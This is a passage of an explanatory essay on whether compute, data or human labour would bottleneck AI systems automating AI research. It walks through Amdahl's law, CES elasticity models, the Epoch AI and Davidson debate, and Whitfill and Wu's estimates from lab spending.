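# Compute, data or talent: what might limit the speed-up of AI research by AI

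## What AI research uses, and what makes one input the bottleneck

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building new AI systems and improving existing ones. Leading companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now give much of this work to AI systems, so each generation helps build the next. Researchers disagree about how much faster AI will progress as a result, and much of the disagreement is about inputs. Research requires people's time, computing power ("compute"), data and calendar time, and AI makes only some of these more plentiful.

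Coding is the simplest example of the problem. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude, Anthropic's own model, writes most of it. But AI progress has not become eight times faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. Part of the gap exists because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, so Anthropic says the eightfold figure is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain. The rest exists because research involves more than writing code.

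### One project, from idea to training run

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a new rule for adjusting a model during training would let it learn as much with less compute. If the researcher is right, the rule would raise algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of capability.

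Coming up with the idea takes people's time and research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. AI systems can help even here. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But somebody has to pick this idea over many others, and Anthropic reports that Claude still lags well behind skilled people in choosing goals.

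The next step is writing the code. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects programs by itself, can do most of this work while the researcher describes the change and checks the outcome. The agent needs inference compute, which is computing power for running trained models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months.

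The researcher then trains two small models, one with the old rule and one with the new, and compares them. This takes experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas. A good result in small models is encouraging but limited evidence, because some improvements depend on scale. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. So the team repeats the comparison on larger models, which takes more chips and more time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, lists the long wait to learn whether an algorithmic change helped among the real-world bottlenecks that benchmark scores leave out.

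If the rule survives, it goes into the training run for the company's next model, along with many other changes. This run uses training compute, the computing power that produces the model the company will release or deploy, and data in the form of text, human demonstrations, and problems with checkable answers for the model to practise on. Chan, Winter and colleagues say such runs can last three months or more. Final runs still use a small part of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that they took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and the other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly feed into a public product.

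One project has thus used six inputs: human labour, inference compute, experimental compute, training compute, data and elapsed time. A company can hire people and buy chips, though both take time. It can also move chips between agents, experiments and training, but computing time given to a coding agent is then unavailable for other uses. Elapsed time is different because more chips can only partly reduce it. They let a team run many experiments at once, but an experiment whose design depends on the last result cannot begin until that result is in.

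### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl explained why adding processors to a computer speeds up a program less than one might expect. The same arithmetic applies to a research project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on work that AI can accelerate and 20 on work that it cannot. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, that part takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI makes it a hundred times faster, the project takes 20.8 days, a speed-up of 4.8. Even if that part became instantaneous, the project would still take 20 days, so it can never go more than five times faster.

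If a share *p* of the work becomes *N* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*) times faster. This overall speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − *p*) as *N* grows.

The example also shows how a bottleneck moves. The unaccelerated work took up a fifth of the project before the speed-up and 20 of 28 days, or 71%, afterwards. Halving those 20 days, which would cut the project to 18 days, would then save far more time than speeding up the accelerated part further. Anthropic describes a similar shift at the company. Once Claude was producing more code, human code review became a new bottleneck, and staff generated far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

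Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies similar reasoning to AI progress as a whole. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, was responding to an Anthropic staff survey about uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise people's output. It estimated that if all staff worked four times as fast with the same supply of chips, research on algorithms would go about 2.15 times as fast, because experiments would still need the same compute. Overall progress would speed up by a factor of only about 1.75, because Redwood attributes roughly a third of it to larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge.

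These numbers rest on judgement. Under other weightings of labour and compute that Redwood Research calls somewhat plausible, the same calculation gives about 1.3 to 2.1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a modelling study, assumes that half of recent progress came from using more compute, which would lower Redwood's 1.75 to about 1.6. Under all of these assumptions, the overall gain is well below fourfold.

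Redwood Research also warns against inferring a speed-up from the share of work that AI does. People spend time learning enough about a task to instruct the AI, and they may use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Having AI do 90% of the work can therefore be worth much less than making staff ten times faster.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but research can change. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI agents that do routine work while people handle whatever is new. It also notes a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which says that a team can use the extra capacity to take on more routine problems in the same time instead of finishing a fixed set sooner. Researchers can also change how they work. A contributor to an online exchange, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, concedes that choosing experiments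 very well could partly make up for running them slowly, but maintains that the slowest step can still hold back a complex process. How far researchers can compensate in this way depends on how well one input can replace another.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two inputs complements when each is useful only with the other, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Bakers and ovens are complements, so a bakery with a single oven gains little from a tenth baker. Gas and electric ovens are substitutes, so a shortage of one does little harm if the other is cheap. Most pairs of inputs lie between these extremes, and the elasticity of substitution measures where.

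A bottleneck is an input whose shortage holds back output, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. It can arise only among complements. In AI research, a coding agent and a human programmer are close to substitutes for many tasks, which is why AI could take over so much coding so quickly. Ideas and experiments are harder to classify. If every idea needs its own large test, a company with a million ideas and a fixed number of chips is like the overstaffed bakery. If better thinking can rule out most of the bad ideas before testing, or get the same information from a smaller test, then thinking partly replaces chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses this dispute and presents the sceptic's argument that machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run the experiments to know what works.

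### Three stages, and three different limits

Commentators often conflate three questions: what limits AI progress today, what would limit it once AI does most but not all research tasks, and what would limit it after full automation, when AI does everything human researchers now do. The answers can differ because when one input becomes abundant, another becomes the bottleneck.

Today people still set the direction, and AI does much of the execution. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reported that all the researchers interviewed expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging, rather than forming hypotheses or analysing results. Automation has since gone further. In April 2026 Anthropic published a safety research project in which AI agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, though people chose the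 problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. More code now adds little by itself. The scarce input may be reviewers' time, good judgement or chips for experiments, and it may differ between companies.

When AI can do only some research tasks, the tasks that only people can do matter more as the others take less effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity that holds even with unlimited compute and depends on the number of human researchers and the share of tasks they still do. If tasks cannot replace one another at all, the ceiling equals Amdahl's limit, which is five times the unautomated level when AI does 80% of the tasks, twenty times at 95% and a hundred times at 99%. The ceiling is higher if tasks can partly replace one another.

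The same paper distinguishes improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency. A more capable AI system can take on additional tasks, but a fixed stock of chips then has to cover all of them. A more efficient system does the same work with less compute, which has the effect of adding researchers.

Partial automation could also bring a burst of progress that then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose compute use is the sum of what two necessary processes require, where AI helps to improve only one of them. As the improved process requires less compute, the other makes up nearly all of the total, and further gains barely reduce it. Some gains also have a limit. If the low-level programs that run on the chips already reach 50% of their possible efficiency, further work can at most double it.

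Anthropic is more optimistic about this stage. It argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because setting direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work and each person could steer far more projects. This is compatible with Amdahl's law, since if people's share is 5%, the maximum speed-up is twentyfold. However, the speed-up of the other 95% would still depend on compute and elapsed time.

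After full automation, human labour no longer limits research, and inference compute determines the number of AI systems that can work as researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. They equate half a million tokens with one researcher's working day, which gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

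With research labour on that scale, the scarce inputs would be those that labour cannot readily produce. Anthropic expects the pace to depend entirely on how much compute is available, or on how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently. The AI researchers Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought compute for experiments would probably be the bottleneck, although they also expected AI to extract significantly more insight from each unit of it. Data could also run short, and time could become a constraint if every new generation of models still needed a training run of several months. Chan, Winter and colleagues mention that developers could avoid long runs by continuing to improve one model after its main training, but they consider it unclear how far this can go.

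So evidence about the bottleneck at one stage does not establish what it will be at another. High salaries for AI researchers show that talent is scarce now, but they are weak evidence about a world in which a data centre can supply it. A company that could still make good use of more researchers today might have more than its chips could support after full automation.

### Intelligence explosion and fast takeoff

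The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion" of ever better designs. Cunningham and colleagues reply that this may not follow, because new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or a scarce input may hold up the cycle of machines designing better machines.

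The current debate centres on a narrower version called the software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone greatly accelerates AI progress while hardware is held fixed. "Software" here covers algorithms, training data and methods for getting more out of a finished model. Researchers single out this version because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note.

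Such an explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this happens when a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, counting both the direct effect and the help from more capable AI. Below that threshold, growth slows if these inputs stay fixed. Fully automating AI research does not by itself guarantee that it will cross the threshold.

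A fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. A software intelligence explosion is one route to it, and growth in hardware could contribute. But algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate without producing a fast takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI becomes very good at optimising algorithms, a task where a quick test shows whether a change worked, while its wider abilities lag because suitable data is lacking.

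## The case that computing power for experiments sets the limit

Suppose a company fully automates AI research and can run the equivalent of a million researchers, but has no more chips than before. People who see compute as the bottleneck expect most of those researchers to spend their time waiting. Machine learning is an empirical field, so each new idea needs a test, and every test uses chips. The AI researchers could write the code and analyse the results almost immediately, but the number of tests they could run on the same chips would limit how fast they made progress.

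Researchers could use the chips better by catching bugs before a run starts, stopping unpromising runs early or designing tests that yield more information. Tom Davidson argues against the compute view in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, but he describes its defenders' response, which is that such savings help only until experiments are as efficient as they can be. Researchers find the easy improvements first, they argue, and the remaining ones take more experiments and more compute. Once efficiency gains can no longer offset this, progress on a fixed stock of chips slows, however many researchers there are.

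The five AI researchers Forethought interviewed also expected a compute bottleneck if 30 digital copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast as a human, giving 900 times as much cognitive labour. Five people's guesses about a situation nobody has observed are weak evidence of how large the effect would be, though all five do this kind of work.

### Why small experiments may not be enough

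Testing ideas on small models saves compute but can miss improvements that depend on scale, such as the transformer. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer makes training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale, but in small-scale tests such improvements brought minimal benefit or even made models worse. A team that tested only small models might therefore discard the ideas that would most improve its large ones.

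If tests have to be reasonably close in size to the best current models, each one becomes more expensive as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the number of useful "near-frontier" experiments as

E = x × (research compute / training compute),

where *x* measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. Suppose a company has as much compute for research as for training its largest model. It can then run one full-sized experiment, or 1,000 experiments if a test at one-thousandth of full size is informative enough. If the largest model's training compute then grows fivefold while research compute only triples, the 1,000 experiments become 600.

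Better algorithms do not raise this number. If a new method doubles what a company gets from each chip, its research chips accomplish twice as much, but so do the chips that train its largest model, so a test at one-thousandth of the new frontier takes up the same share of chips as before. On this account, a company cannot end the shortage by making its algorithms more efficient, even though automated researchers would be sure to work on that.

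All of this depends on *x* staying roughly constant. If AI researchers learned to predict large-scale results from much smaller tests, *x* would rise and the shortage of computing power would ease. Davidson also doubts that progress requires near-frontier experiments at all.

### How companies divide their compute

Company spending gives some idea of how much compute research uses. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. It started from press reports that put OpenAI's costs at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in total. It then estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025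 cost roughly $500 million.

The estimate is rough. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter of that year are projections. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had to estimate the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip ($1.50 to $3). But the main conclusion would hold even if these numbers were far off. Taking the highest value for all three gives about $1.2 billion for GPT-4.5, still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

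Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took about 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

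Denain and Wu also checked whether companies behind the frontier use a larger share of their compute for final runs. One would expect this if exploration takes a lot of compute, because these companies can learn from the leaders which ideas work and so should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Experiments accounted for only part of the remaining 77% to 90% of spending. The rest paid for synthetic data and for models that the companies never released. Chips also often sit idle between experiments or while researchers debug a failed run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

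The division of compute is good evidence that experiments matter, since companies probably wouldn't spend billions of dollars on them otherwise, but it is much weaker evidence that labour cannot replace them. A company might run many experiments because that costs less than having scarce researchers think longer about each idea. If AI made that thinking cheaper, the same company might run fewer experiments.

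The supply of chips has also been growing quickly, so today's companies are an imperfect guide to what would happen if that supply were fixed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If the pace of data-centre construction slowed this growth, experiments might lose compute first. Epoch AI notes that companies could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger fraction of their compute. Research would then have to use what was left.

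### AI researchers also run on chips

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on the same chips that their experiments need, so a company with a fixed stock of chips has to choose between more researchers and more experiments. If it gives nearly all the chips to the researchers, they have almost none left for testing their ideas, while giving nearly all to experiments leaves few new ideas to test.

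This competition has become noticeable only recently. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 100-fold growth in six months that OpenAI reported in July 2026. This implies that coding agents' share of research compute was at most 1% at the start, since it cannot now exceed 100%, but the growth figure alone does not show how large the share has become. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would make almost no difference to experiments, whereas a rise from 0.3% to 30% would take nearly a third of the chips away from other research uses.

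Other figures confirm the rapid growth but don't establish the level. OpenAI found that the median research employee's use of Codex, its coding agent, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay. A sequel, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, puts the figure at $2,400 in October.

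The sequel to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also describes a survey in which OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute. This counts against the strict view that experimental compute is the only thing holding a team back. If it were, losing 30% of it would slow the team by 30%, and the agents would do nothing to make up for the loss. The researchers evidently think they are also short of labour. However, the question was hypothetical, and their answer applies to today's mix of people, agents and chips. A team with a thousand times as much AI labour might value its compute very differently.

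An episode in August 2026 suggests that OpenAI usually has other work for its chips. On August 7, the company restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model at the time, for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips it allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI takes this as a sign that researchers moved the compute to other training and experiments. One would expect such a shift if worthwhile experiments were waiting for chips, but the data don't measure how valuable the replacement work was.

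OpenAI describes compute as "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. It also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Codex use rose at the same time, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a great deal, so it is unclear from the record which of the two made the extra experiments possible.

### The economists' version

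In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an early 2025 post for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett put the compute argument in economic terms. Epoch AI had earlier concluded that a software intelligence explosion was about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. Erdil and Barnett argue that research also needs data from experiments, and that any acceleration could last only until compute ran short. How long that would take depends on how strongly experiments and researchers' insight complement each other.

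Davidson's reply restates the argument with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, a standard formula for how two inputs combine to produce an output:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In AI research, *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is cognitive labour, meaning the thinking that people and AI systems do. All three are measured relative to today, so each now equals 1. The weight *α* (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the importance of compute relative to labour. At today's mix, a 1% increase in compute raises the pace by *α*%, and a 1% increase in labour raises it by (1 − *α*)%.

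The remaining symbol, *ρ* (rho), controls how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). When *ρ* is negative, *σ* is below 1 and the inputs are complements. As *ρ* approaches zero, *σ* approaches 1 and the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function.

Now keep compute at 1 and let labour grow. If *ρ* is negative, L^ρ gets smaller as *L* gets larger. With *ρ* = −0.4, for example, L^ρ is 1 today, about 0.16 with 100 times the labour and about 0.06 with 1,000 times. As labour grows without limit, the whole labour term disappears and leaves

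Y = α^(1/ρ).

This is the ceiling, the fastest pace possible with today's compute, however much labour is added. If the two inputs have equal weights, *α* is 0.5 and the ceiling is 2^(1/|*ρ*|) times today's pace. That is about 6 times (2^2.5) for *ρ* = −0.4 and 32 times (2^5) for *ρ* = −0.2. The table shows how quickly the pace approaches each ceiling, with the Cobb-Douglas case for comparison.

| Cognitive labour, relative to today | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) |
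|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

In the first row, ten times the labour multiplies the pace by between 2.4 and 3.2, depending on the case, a difference that would be very hard to detect by watching AI companies. The three cases differ clearly only after labour has grown a hundredfold or more. A speed-up in the early years of automation would therefore reveal little about whether a ceiling exists or how high it is.

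Equal weights are also an assumption. The ceiling is sensitive to *α*, which sets the weights, though Davidson treats it as the less important of the two parameters. The ceilings would fall to about 2 and 4 times today's pace if compute had a weight of 0.75, and rise to 32 and 1,024 times if it had a weight of 0.25.

The calculation also favours AI labour, because it assumes that labour can grow without taking chips from experiments. The ceiling is proportional to *K*, so if a company moved half of its experimental compute to running AI researchers, a ceiling of 5.7 would drop to about 2.8.

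### From a ceiling to a slowdown

A sixfold acceleration would still be dramatic, so the ceiling alone does not rule out very fast progress. The argument also needs ideas to become harder to find. Whitfill and Wu combine the two by writing the growth rate of algorithmic quality, *A*, as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ − 1) × F^λ.

Here *F* is the research effort that the CES formula yields from compute and labour, *θ* (theta) is a constant and *λ* (lambda) accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. If *φ* (phi) is below 1, ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If compute and labour are complements and compute is fixed, *F* cannot rise above its ceiling, so growth must eventually slow as *A* increases. Growth could keep accelerating only if *φ* were above 1. But then a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill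 and Wu consider fairly implausible.

A simple example shows how soon the slowdown could come. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. A company with unlimited AI labour and *ρ* = −0.4 would begin at 5.7 times today's pace. Its pace would fall to 2.8 times today's after one doubling of efficiency, 1.4 times after two, and below today's after three. Epoch AI claims in its post that an elasticity of 0.7 is enough to make an explosion fizzle out before efficiency has improved tenfold. Davidson writes that he does not know how Epoch AI reached that figure. The assumptions in this example would produce it, since three doublings are an eightfold improvement, but other assumptions about how quickly ideas get harder to find would give a different answer.

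### A number borrowed from manufacturing

The elasticity of 0.7 comes from a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated how easily labour and capital replace each other in US manufacturing. It means that if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital, manufacturers increase the amount of capital per worker by about 7%. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4, raising the ceiling from 5 to 5.7 times today's pace. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of *ρ* run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace.

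Epoch AI offers the manufacturing estimate as one example and acknowledges that it knows of no good estimate for AI research. Applying the manufacturing estimate to AI research assumes that chips relate to researchers roughly as machines relate to factory workers, and that the elasticity stays constant far outside the range in which economists measured it. According to Davidson, the ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour a thousandfold or more. The estimate also concerns additional workers of the usual kind, but AI researchers might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

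Epoch AI gives two further reasons to expect a compute bottleneck. First, of the software fields it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each increasing about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments contribute to progress, but Epoch AI concedes that the pattern cannot show whether labour could take their place. Second, programming libraries, laboratory equipment and early AI coding tools had already automated much of the work of research without causing explosive progress. That evidence concerns how research tasks depend on one another more than how labour depends on compute, and it predates the coding agents of 2026.

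Epoch AI concludes from this evidence, which it admits is of low quality, that an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely by default, though AI research could be an exception. Better data, from AI companies' own spending, have not yet settled the question. Whitfill and Wu used them to estimate the elasticity and found that compute and labour were substitutes if they counted total research compute but complements if they counted near-frontier experiments.

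## Whether AI labour can make up for scarce computing power

The elasticity that Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing implies that even unlimited AI labour would speed up progress only about sixfold. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives seven reasons to think that labour can replace compute more easily in AI research than in a factory. He puts most weight on the possibility that AI can be improved without large experiments.

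### Davidson's replies to the compute argument

The CES formula describes production in which the scarcest input limits output. Davidson thinks AI research may be different because there are several routes to better AI and only one has to work. Researchers who lacked chips could extrapolate from small experiments or design more informative ones. They could also improve scaffolding, the software that lets a finished model use tools and carry out long tasks, or have models generate training data for their successors. Each route has its own *ρ*, and researchers would take whichever made the best use of abundant labour.

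A shortage of compute therefore holds back progress only if it holds back every route. But a route also has to produce a lot of progress, and Davidson does not estimate how much any of these would produce. Some of them also need chips, since generating training data takes inference compute.

Davidson's next reason is that the economists' ceilings seem too low. If trillions of superintelligent researchers joined the AI companies today, they could optimise every piece of software, think of much better ideas and get more out of each experiment. He finds it implausible that this would speed up progress less than tenfold, which would rule out a *ρ* below about −0.3. He also doubts a ceiling below 30, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.2. He expects manufacturing data to exaggerate the bottleneck because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. His doubt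 about low ceilings influences his preferred range for *ρ* more than any other reason, but it rests on his intuition and conversations with AI researchers. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

More efficient algorithms would also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If training a model of a given capability takes half as much compute, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Davidson co-wrote, notes that algorithmic improvements have had this effect in the past. Both labour and the number of experiments would then grow during a software intelligence explosion, whereas the compute argument relies on the number of experiments staying fixed. However, the gain disappears if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, as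 they do in Whitfill and Wu's formula for near-frontier experiments.

Davidson also expects a shortage of compute to limit the gains from smarter and faster researchers less than the gains from more researchers. He cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times, which is already slightly above the ceiling of 5.7 for unlimited labour. If they are right, and were not assuming extra chips, that ceiling is too low.

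Eight guesses are weak evidence, and higher-quality researchers do not necessarily remove a ceiling. If one excellent researcher merely does the work of ten ordinary ones, this counts in the formula as ten times the labour, and the ceiling does not change. Better researchers raise the ceiling only if they learn more from each experiment, which has the same effect as giving them more compute.

Davidson's remaining reasons concern the economists' estimates, which are hard to get right even for factories. He calls it "heroic" to stretch them so far beyond the range that economists observed, and adds that the CES formula has little empirical support. These objections make the ceiling less trustworthy, but they don't justify raising it, because nobody has tested a *ρ* of zero that far out either.

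Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms at first struggle to use extra workers with the same equipment, but later invent production methods that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, where human firms take years or decades. But new ways of doing research may themselves need testing. He also mentions an extreme example, tentatively credited to Ryan Greenblatt, in which countless AI researchers work through a neural network's calculations in their heads and need no experimental compute. Davidson says this isn't feasible. AI researchers run on chips, so this approach would presumably use far more compute than it saved.

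Davidson concludes that *ρ* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher if compute and labour have equal weights. His claim that the exact value matters little in the early stages of an explosion is only roughly true, because the pace at the two ends of his range already differs threefold with 1,000 times today's labour. With 100,000 times the labour, the pace would be about 20 times today's if *ρ* is −0.2 and 316 times if it is 0.

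Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Effective training compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the whole increase would have to come from software. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that algorithmic efficiency now grows between 3 and 10 times a year, depending on which improvements are counted. At those rates, a 100,000-fold gain would take between five and ten and a half years. To fit it into one year, progress would have to average 5 to 10 times today's pace, even as new ideas become harder to find. A ceiling of 5.7 would make that nearly impossible. A large acceleration could still fall short of Davidson's definition, and he says it is hard to know whether he and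 Epoch AI disagree on the overall conclusion.

Even a *ρ* of zero would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute has about two-thirds of the weight in research and labour about one-third. If compute is fixed, this divides the returns to research effort by three, which brings all their estimates of those returns below the level needed for progress to keep accelerating.

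### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution directly, with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. If each researcher needs a certain amount of compute and has little use for more, the mix should have changed less. The simpler of their two models is

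ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the average wage and *r* is the price of compute. Each company has its own constant, which allows for lasting differences between them. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, a *σ* of 0.7 means that compute per employee rises about fivefold, and a *σ* of 1 means that it rises tenfold.

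The method assumes that companies do their research as cheaply as they can and that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. It also needs figures that companies rarely publish. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from the data provider PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They estimated the price of compute from cloud rental rates, guessing which chips each company used each year.

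Whitfill and Wu had the least information on research compute. A news report said that OpenAI spent one dollar on it for every three on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to all four companies in every year. They estimated each company's training compute by adding up the compute used to train the models it released, and repeated the previous year's figure when it released no major model.

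On these data, the simpler model gives a *σ* of 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 if the estimate also allows for errors in the underlying data. The larger standard error would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.9.

The other model replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, so a company needs more research compute as its largest training runs grow. This model's estimate of *σ* is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is not significantly different from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without more experiments.

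The two models give opposite answers because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Wages fell as a share of research spending, while a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages. In the simpler model, companies shifted their spending towards the cheaper input, as they would if labour and compute were substitutes. But the largest training runs grew so fast that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In the frontier-experiments model, companies therefore spent a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't replace it with labour.

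Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with parts of the data removed and with compute prices calculated differently. The table gives their estimates of *σ*, followed in brackets by the standard errors that allow for data errors.

| Data | Research compute and labour | Near-frontier experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
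| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the last row differs. Its elasticity of 0.89 makes compute and labour weak complements, although the estimate is too imprecise to exclude 1. An elasticity of 0.89 corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.12, which is inside Davidson's preferred range and would put the ceiling above 300 times today's pace.

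The frontier-experiments results look steadier, but they depend heavily on assuming a fixed ratio of research to training compute. With that ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes in the data. Once the regression accounts for training compute, only differences in staff numbers remain to be explained. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot. The fixed ratio also affects the simpler model, because a company that trained a larger model for commercial reasons would appear to have bought more research compute.

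Whitfill and Wu see something in favour of each model. The simpler one has better data behind it, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should have left *σ* about the same. Instead, *σ* fell from 2.58 to −0.10. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with Cunningham and others. That paper calls the findings "inconclusive" and says it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute.

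### Whether small experiments predict large ones

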